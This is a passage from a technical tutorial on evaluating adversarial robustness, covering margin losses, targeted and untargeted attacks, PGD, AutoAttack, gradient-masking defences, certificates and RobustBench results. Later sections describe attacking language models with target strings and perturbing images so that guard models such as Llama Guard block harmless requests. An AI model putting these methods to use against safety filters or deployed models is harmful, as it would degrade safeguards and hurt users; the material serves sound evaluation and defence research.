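The margin $M_t$ is how far the target's logit falls below the highest other logit. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the margin is 1.0 for dog and 1.9 for fox. It becomes negative once the target has the highest logit. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted $\max(M_t,-\kappa)$ term. With $\kappa=0$, this term stops decreasing once the target ties with the highest other logit. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target leads by $\kappa$. The untargeted version of the margin is $\max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_y$, which is positive when the model misclassifies the input.

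Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits. Attacks using cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, produced perturbations about a quarter larger in L2 norm than attacks using the margin loss. They explain that the slope of cross-entropy changes so much during the search that no fixed weight balances it against the size of the perturbation.

Later results are less one-sided. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the margin and cross-entropy losses perform about equally well on most models, and that the margin loss is slightly better on some. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable single loss on average, but that cross-entropy beats it in some cases and using both in one run works better than using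 either alone. The margin loss is still in use. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, switched to it as one of several changes that strengthened their attack.

### A three-class example

Suppose a linear model correctly classifies an image as A, and the other classes are B and C. To make B score higher than A, an attacker must close the gap between their scores, which depends on the difference between their weights. The earlier formula for the linear case applies with $w_A-w_B$ in place of $w$, so an L-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can close a gap of at most $\varepsilon\|w_A-w_B\|_1$.

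| Class | A's lead on the clean image | L1 norm of the weight difference | Budget that closes the lead | A's smallest possible lead at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 | −0.13 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 2.06 |

At 8/255, or about 0.031, the untargeted attack succeeds because B can overtake A. The attack targeted at C fails because A still leads C by at least 2.06. Someone who ran only the targeted attack would wrongly conclude that the model is robust on this image.

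The 0.1 for C is a lower bound, because C's score must also exceed B's, which starts 2.5 higher. If the weights of B and C differ by an L1 norm of 10, the smallest value the table allows, an attack targeting C needs a budget of at least 0.25.

### Which wrong class to aim at

A targeted success rate means little unless the author explains how the target class was chosen. Carlini and Wagner report three versions. In the average case, they pick a wrong class at random. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and report the result for the easiest, and in the worst case they report the result for the hardest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view.

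On handwritten digits, the average L2 size of the perturbations was 1.94 in the best case, 3.47 in the average case and 6.03 in the worst. With the same network and attack, the choice of target alone changed the apparent robustness by a factor of three. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the experiment covered only 100 random targets per image, so the best case looks somewhat harder than it is and the worst case somewhat easier.

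Alexey Kurakin and colleagues proposed approximating the worst case with less computation by aiming at the least-likely class, the one the model scores lowest on the clean image. This takes a single attack per image and rules out near misses such as one breed of dog for another. But the lowest-scoring class is not always the hardest to reach. In the linear case, the required budget is the lead divided by the norm of the weight difference, and the score reflects only the lead. If the example had a fourth class D that trailed A by 1, with a weight-difference norm of 50, a budget of 0.02 would be enough to reach it, so D would be easier to reach than B despite scoring lower.

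Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, used this ratio to choose targets in attacks on deep networks. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, try only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, to save time. Melamed and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring classes, divided each lead by the norm of the corresponding difference in gradients, and attacked the nine with the smallest ratios. On the robust models they tested, this attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on several more. For two of the extra ImageNet images, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score, too low for AutoAttack's targeted attacks to try them.

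Difficulty also depends on the starting class, and changing one class into another can be harder than the reverse. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced a "hardness" measure for each pair of source and target digits. In an experiment in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), a targeted attack turned 94.4% of 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of 7s into 9s. An average over all pairs would hide that difference, which matters if the attacker benefits from only one of the two errors.

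### Hardness inversion

If an attack makes the model answer $t$, and $t$ is not the correct class, the model has made an error. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success:

$$\{\delta: f(x+\delta)=t\}\;\subseteq\;\{\delta: f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

A sound evaluation cannot find a model weaker against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones when both use the same images, budget and knowledge. A result that shows greater weakness to targeted attacks under these conditions is called hardness inversion, and it means that the untargeted search missed perturbations that exist.

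Suppose a paper tests 100 correctly classified images and reports 30 untargeted successes and 45 successes with random targets. The untargeted result alone would put robust accuracy at 70%, but the 45 targeted successes are also errors, so it is at most 55%. If the untargeted attack broke any images that the targeted one did not, the true figure is below 55%. A stricter check is to attack every wrong class in turn. If both attacks were exact, this would succeed on the same images as an untargeted attack, because every error assigns the image to some wrong class. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every class and keeping the closest result.

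Gowal and colleagues show how the inversion arises even in a linear model with one input value and three classes. With illustrative numbers, let $\delta$ range from −1 to 1, and let the correct class lead B by $1-0.9\delta$ and C by $1+1.5\delta$. Increasing $\delta$ narrows the lead over B to 0.1 but never closes it, while decreasing $\delta$ far enough makes C win. An untargeted search with the margin loss reduces the correct class's lead over the closest other class, which is B when $\delta$ is positive. If the search starts at a positive $\delta$, it moves to $\delta=1$ and stops there, with the model still correct. A search aimed at C decreases $\delta$ from any starting point and succeeds.

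With one random start, the untargeted search succeeds half the time, and with two independent starts it succeeds 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Two starts of the untargeted search found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. Attacking each wrong class in turn found an error in every case where one existed, and they prove that this always holds for linear models. No such proof covers deep networks, and they constructed cases in which the untargeted search does better.

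Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both goals for this reason. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that a targeted loss is sometimes simpler to write for an unusual defence. But finding no inversion proves little, because both searches may have failed.

Papers disagree about which kind of attack is "stronger", partly because they use the word in two senses. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks less powerful, since an attacker who can force any chosen label can do more with the model. Kurakin and colleagues call targeted attacks weaker because they lower accuracy less. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) also calls targeted attacks weaker, based on its own tests, but some of its results suggest that the attacks failed to find adversarial examples that exist. On an undefended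 CIFAR-10 classifier, one targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, and another raised it, which a worst-case attack cannot do. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, their targeted attacks succeeded every time on undefended networks.

### Which goal fits which threat

The untargeted goal is the right default for a claim that a model is robust, because a model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one. A claim that an attack is powerful should be tested with the targeted goal, since causing a chosen error is harder than causing just any error. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers on defences usually report untargeted results and papers on attacks report targeted ones, which in each case is the harder test of the paper's claim.

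The number of classes complicates the choice of goal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but random targets on ImageNet, where it calls the targeted result more meaningful. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from one terrier to another. This counts as an error under the formal definition but is hardly a security problem. A defence that fails only in this way still doesn't meet a claim of untargeted robustness, so it is better to narrow the claim to the errors that matter.

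Real attackers often want a specific error. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), the goal is to make an object detector miss the people in an image, so the attack fails if the detector finds them but mislabels a nearby car. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can use any error. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) treats disruption of traffic-sign recognition as an untargeted goal and finds it easier to achieve than a chosen misreading.

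Many threats fall between causing any error and causing one chosen error. Someone who wants a car to drive through a junction may not care whether it reads the stop sign as a speed limit or as a priority sign, but reading it as "no entry" would not help them. Bauer, Reiter and Sharif (2023) propose a measure called group-based robustness, under which an attack succeeds if it moves inputs from one set of classes into another. They find that the usual targeted and untargeted measures misjudge this kind of threat. Untargeted tests count errors that are useless to the attacker, and tests with one fixed target leave out other errors that would serve the same purpose.

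### Two classes and false alarms

With only two classes, the two goals coincide, because the only wrong label for a malicious file is "harmless". Errors can still go in either direction, and a single robust accuracy can hide which direction is more common. Suppose a filter correctly classifies equal numbers of harmless and harmful images, and an attack then flips 80% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. Robust accuracy is 55%, even though the filter still catches 90% of the harmful images and avoids false alarms on only 20% of the harmless ones.

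Most work on safety filters concerns evasion. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) study attacks that cause harmless requests to be blocked by guard models, which screen images and text before they reach a main model. The attacker publishes slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes, and the filter blocks ordinary requests from people who download and use them. This harms both the users and the service, since users lose trust in it and may switch the filter off. A competitor could have a motive for such an attack even though it lets no harmful content through.

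For a harmless image, the only wrong decision is "unsafe", so any error and the chosen error are the same. But guard models also assign a category of risk, so an attacker can aim for a particular category. With L-infinity changes of up to 16/255, Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 Vision, an openly available guard model, flag harmless images in 82.8% and 84.3% of trials on two datasets. When the model also had to assign the category of violent crimes, the attack succeeded in 80.6% of trials, and for sex-related crimes it succeeded in 79.8%. The narrower goals were only slightly harder, so an attacker could also choose what an innocent user appears to have done. The attack requires full access to the guard model, and images made for one guard model set off another less than 4% of the time.

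### Models that write text

A language model chooses its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The target can therefore be a whole string $t_1,\dots,t_k$, and the targeted loss adds up over its tokens:

$$L(x',t)=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p(t_j\mid x',\,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Each token in the target string has to be likely given the input and the target tokens before it. If the target has ten tokens, each with a conditional probability of 0.9, a model that samples its output produces the full string only about 35% of the time. If the model always picks the most probable token, the right token has to rank first at all ten positions, so the attack must meet ten margin conditions instead of one.

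Requiring the exact string makes success easy to check but can undercount it. An attacker who wants a product review summarised as "not recommended" would be just as happy with "best avoided". Checking only the first few words can overcount success, because the model may start with the target phrase and then contradict it.

Arithmetic avoids both problems. In one experiment in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the model multiplies numbers and the attacker tries to make it output the correct answer plus one. For 12 × 12 the target is 145, which is certainly wrong and which the model would rarely give by accident. Across its experiments, the paper finds that models are hardest to defend when the task is difficult and the attacker's goal is easy, so the success rate for one chosen string is weak evidence of the rate for other strings.

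The untargeted goal is harder to carry over to text models. Lowering the probability of the correct label far enough guarantees an error in a classifier, but lowering the probability of the reference answer "Paris" in a text model may only produce "The capital of France is Paris", which is still correct. An untargeted attack on a text model therefore needs a separate rule for what counts as an error. A program can check a sum or run code, but a human or another model has to judge a summary, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate.

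Even when a model can only choose among a few options, the evaluation needs a rule for what counts as an error, because changing the input text can change the right answer. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that return a probability, an option or a level instead of free text. It keeps only the 5,586 altered inputs that a review found to preserve the answer, and attacks only decisions that were correct to begin with. In *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), checking that labels still applied substantially reduced measured attack success on both text and images.

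The test for hardness inversion depends on the same rule. A targeted success counts as an untargeted one only if the target string is wrong under that rule. If the target is an unusual but correct answer, or if a different judge scores each goal, a higher targeted rate may come from the scoring rather than the search. Ordinary mistakes raise the untargeted rate, as they do for classifiers, but a model will almost never produce a long, specific target string by chance.

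## Searching for the worst perturbation and reporting robustness

Evaluators search for the worst perturbation in the ball because no practical formula gives it for a deep network. They then count the images on which the search fails. If 30 of 100 images have a successful perturbation but the search finds one for only 20, the model appears 80% robust when it is actually 70% robust.

### From one step to many

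The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once, at the clean image, and moves every value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel stored as 120 becomes 128 if its gradient is positive and 112 if it is negative. For a linear model, this is the worst perturbation within the budget. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that raises the loss at 120 may lower it at 124.

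Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The L-infinity version that Mądry and colleagues use is

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity bound, the projection clips each value, so the pixel at 120 stays between 112 and 128. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss.

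Suppose the step size is 2/255 and the pixel's gradient stays positive. The pixel moves through 122, 124 and 126, then reaches 128 on the fourth step. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. With this step size, an attack that stops after three steps cannot use the full budget. If the gradient turns negative at 126, the pixel goes back to 124, and it may alternate between the two values until changes elsewhere in the image alter its gradient.

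Most attacks start at a random point in the ball, because different starting points can lead to different maxima of the loss. With steps of 2/255, a pixel that starts at 112 needs eight steps to reach 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size when training on CIFAR-10, which can move a pixel 14 of those 16 units.

Other norms need different projections. Under L2, the attack shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is $\varepsilon$. Under L1, it shrinks every change by the same amount, setting the smallest ones to zero, until the total is $\varepsilon$. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) show in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that the projection has to happen during the search. They gave L1 attacks an additional limit on the change to any single value. Attacks that obeyed this limit at every step kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success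 than attacks whose finished perturbations were clipped to fit. Clipping at the end discards part of the perturbation, when the search can no longer use that part of the budget elsewhere.

### AutoAttack

To run PGD, the evaluator must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice can make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be little stronger than one with 50.

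Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget, which takes the pixel at 120 to an edge of its range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks the loss after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. A run that halves its step size at each of the first three checks goes from 16/255 to 2/255, so it searches widely at first and then makes smaller adjustments.

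The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Under cross-entropy, replacing the best fixed-step version of PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed steps but replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered it to 50.42%.

Cross-entropy can fail because of the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves all the labels unchanged, but logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become 200, 100 and 10. The score for "dog" is then about $10^{-44}$, the score for "cat" rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model on which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. PGD barely worked on it until they divided the logits by a constant. To avoid the problem they proposed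 a ratio of logit differences:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph, the loss is −1.0/1.9, or −0.53, both before and after the multiplication. With this loss, Auto-PGD lowered the average to 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

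| Attack | How it searches | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | follows the gradient away from the correct class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted ratio loss | follows the gradient towards a chosen class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradient | 5,000 queries |

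An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Measuring accuracy under each attack separately and reporting the lowest figure can make the model look more robust. If one attack breaks two of five images and another breaks only a different one, accuracy under the first attack is 60%, but only 40% of the images survive both.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They present it as a minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it finds every error.

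The number of test images also affects how precisely robustness is measured. The software guide to RobustBench by Croce and colleagues includes a demonstration on 50 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly without an attack, 29 (58%) under ordinary PGD, and 26 (52%) under two of AutoAttack's components. The same model scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on the standard test set. This score is higher than both 50-image results, even though the full attack is stronger, because a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 7 points. The full test set of 10,000 images reduces that to about half a point. Smaller samples are still common. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images per model, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

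### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD against the current model, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. This approximates the min-max problem, with PGD used for the inner maximum and the parameter updates for the outer minimum. With seven attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

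It isn't obvious that training on the worst perturbation should work, because that perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that if the loss is smooth and the defender finds the exact maximum, the gradient at that point gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

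They also examined whether PGD gets close to the true maximum. For each of five images, they started it from 100,000 random points in the ball. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that a rare, isolated maximum could still exist.

Their CIFAR-10 model has held up well since:

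| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 87.3% |
| one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

On RobustBench, a version of the model with 87.14% clean accuracy scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so stronger attacks have lowered the original estimate by less than two points. Testing only with the one-step attack would have overstated the model's robustness by about 12 points.

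The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at large budgets, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. A robust decision boundary has to separate whole balls instead of single points, which takes a larger network.

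### How published defences hid their weaknesses

Many other defences only made the search fail. A gradient-based attack can miss a perturbation because the gradient is zero, random or wrong, and none of this removes the perturbation from the ball. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on unusable gradients. Adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had stated. Four cases show the scale of the errors:

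| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero, but going from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the code and may change the label. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step but still leads to successful perturbations.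 Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

Random resizing and padding gives a different gradient each time. Its designers thought that attacking a large number of random choices at once was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, which gives a direction that works for most of them. Accuracy fell to zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. PixelDefend cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, which takes so many sequential computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing as it is propagated back through them. An approximate gradient solved that problem too. The defense they only partly broke was Defense-GAN, a similar method for handwritten digits,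 on which their practical attack succeeded 45% of the time.

The two remaining defences both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness.

The same mistakes have recurred with newer methods. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generation model to remove perturbations. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples. Talluri also cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Evaluations of adversarially trained models can therefore be unsound too.

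### Checks for an evaluator

Several logical relations must hold if a search is working properly, and checking each one can reveal a failure even when the true robust accuracy is unknown. Most of the relations below come from Athalye and colleagues.

- Many steps should beat one step. If they don't, the longer search is probably stuck.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper. The white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from another model left 67%.
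- A large enough budget should defeat any model. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which only a failed attack can explain.
- Random sampling should find nothing that the gradient search missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the ball.
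- Success should rise with the budget and never rise when the allowed set shrinks. In one ImageNet test by Shirian and colleagues, an L1 attack succeeded on 63.50% of images with no limit on single values, and on 67.25% when they limited each value to a change of 4/255. Every perturbation allowed in the second test was also allowed in the first, so the first search missed some.
- Extra steps and restarts should stop making a difference. On Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, 40 steps from one random start left 93.2% accuracy, and 100 steps from each of 20 starts left 89.3%. Reporting the first figure would have been premature.

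A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to think about why the defence might stop existing attacks and to build a new attack around that reason. Running known attacks with default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned them against older defences. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set in machine learning, so if the designer changes the defence after seeing the result, someone has to attack the new version afresh. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

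### What a proof adds

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable on one image, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust on that image. Proving robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound.

The two bounds can be very close. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 model published in 2020 that its designers trained to be easy to verify. At 8/255, 32.24% of the test images are provably robust and 32.64% survive AutoAttack, which leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 images undecided. But the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. A model with 60% robust accuracy under attack and no proof is almost certainly more robust in practice, although its exact robustness is unknown.

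One way to prove robustness is to calculate the range of values that each unit in the network can take. If a pixel is 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, it lies between 0.47 and 0.53. The verifier passes such ranges through the layers, and if the correct class has the highest logit throughout the final ranges, the proof is complete. However, the ranges don't capture how units depend on each other. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone only show that it lies between −0.06 and 0.06. Over many layers, the ranges become so much wider than necessary that the proof fails, even on images where no attack exists. More precise methods track some of these dependencies but require more computation.

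Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, avoids looking inside the network. It takes a classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and outputs the label that $f$ gives most often. If $f$ gives that label with probability $p$ greater than one half, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

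$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst classifier consistent with $p$, which has a flat boundary. Moving the image a distance $r$ straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of the label from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $r=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For any other classifier with the same $p$, the label keeps its majority at least up to that distance, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

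In practice, the defender has to estimate $p$ from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. With only 100 copies, the bound on $p$ drops to 0.933 and the radius to 0.75, even if all of them get the same label. The certificate is therefore statistical, and it applies to $g$, not to $f$ on its own.

A radius of 1.16 is more than twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but less than the 1.74 needed to cover every L-infinity change of up to 8/255. With $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 1.74 would require $p$ to be about 0.9997. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a perturbation of length 1.16, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only 0.76/255, less than one step in an 8-bit image file. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

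Bugs in the verification software can also make a robustness proof wrong. Talluri cites a test suite, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Researchers who claim certified robustness should therefore name the verifier as well as the norm and the radius.

### Where the standard benchmark stands

RobustBench tries to exclude defences that only obstruct the search for adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues accept a model only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its output is deterministic, and it runs no optimisation loop when classifying. These conditions rule out the main causes of failure in the 2018 defences. The maintainers argue that defences that violate these conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they have concrete provable guarantees.

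Even so, AutoAttack overrates some of the models it lists. RobustBench therefore publishes both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which may come from an attack adapted to the model. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is an AutoAttack score. The model adds a component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features, to an existing adversarially trained network. An attack that uses an approximate gradient for this component lowers the result to 73.10%. Similar cases appear elsewhere on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100:

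| Added component and dataset | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

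In every row, the added component seems to help under AutoAttack, but under the adapted attack the model does slightly worse than the original. An improvement of one or two points from a component added to a trained network is suspect until someone has attacked that component directly.

The unmodified WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, published in 2024, is the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 by best known robust accuracy. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues is almost 30 points behind in robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the research.

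In VanillaBench, Bunzel compares the accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models on unmodified images. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | All robust models against the same or a similar design | All robust models against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
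|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The comparison with similar designs gives the fairest estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy. The gap to the best ordinary model also reflects differences in architecture and training data, but it is the relevant figure for someone choosing between the best available systems. Bunzel matched about half of the models to a related design because no exact counterpart had a published accuracy. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure most, from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The largest shortfall for any CIFAR-10 model is 54.77 points, between the best ordinary model and the verifiable model with 44.73% clean accuracy.

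The most robust CIFAR-10 models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. Larger networks and more training data have improved both clean and robust accuracy but have not closed the gap, which is still more than 20 points for the ten best CIFAR-100 models.

### Testing with more than one norm

Each leaderboard figure covers one norm and one budget. Talluri tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Robust accuracy averaged over the three norms was 12.3 points below the L-infinity figure, and robust accuracy under each model's worst norm was 23.5 points below it. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging.

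This happens because adversarial training at 8/255 never includes large changes to individual values. Its perturbations can have an L1 size as large as 96, because they can change all 3,072 values slightly. Talluri's largest L1 budget was 10, about a tenth of that, but an attacker can use it to change 20 values by 0.5 each.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. An L1 budget of 10 is not equivalent to an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and a smaller L1 budget would have produced a smaller gap. Some of the accuracies Talluri lists also differ from those on RobustBench. Talluri lists one model from a 2022 paper at 71.07%, while RobustBench lists the stronger of that paper's two models at 63.35%. Talluri also summarises a larger 2023 study by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing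 under the worst of these attacks.

Even testing under several norms leaves some things out. An L1 budget, for example, limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks need large changes to individual values by capping the change to each value while keeping the L1 budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. Most of these attacks therefore did not need their large changes, although people usually assume that L1 attacks succeed by changing a few values a lot. Results varied much more for models with adversarial training, so the finding for ordinary models does not carry over to them.

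A robustness claim therefore has to state the norm and budget along with the robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also ask that it state the attacker's access to the model, and VanillaBench makes a good case for reporting the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, a full statement would be 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images, against a white-box attacker limited to L-infinity changes of 8/255, as measured by AutoAttack. Someone who also needs robustness to L1 or L2 changes would have to test for it separately.

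### Bounded attacks on current multimodal models

Bounded image attacks still work on the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, but how well they work depends mainly on how much access the attacker has to the model. Shi and colleagues had the parameters of one guard model, and their altered photographs triggered it in more than 80% of trials but triggered other guard models less than 4% of the time.

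Researchers outside the companies can attack closed models only by transfer or by queries. The 3.8% success rate against GPT-5.4 under a strict similarity threshold came from transfer, and it is a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images. The true share might be much higher, since access to the parameters raised success by a factor of about 20 in the guard-model experiment. Reading 3.8% as a robust accuracy of 96.2% would repeat the mistake made with the 2018 defences, which seemed robust because the attacks lacked a usable gradient.

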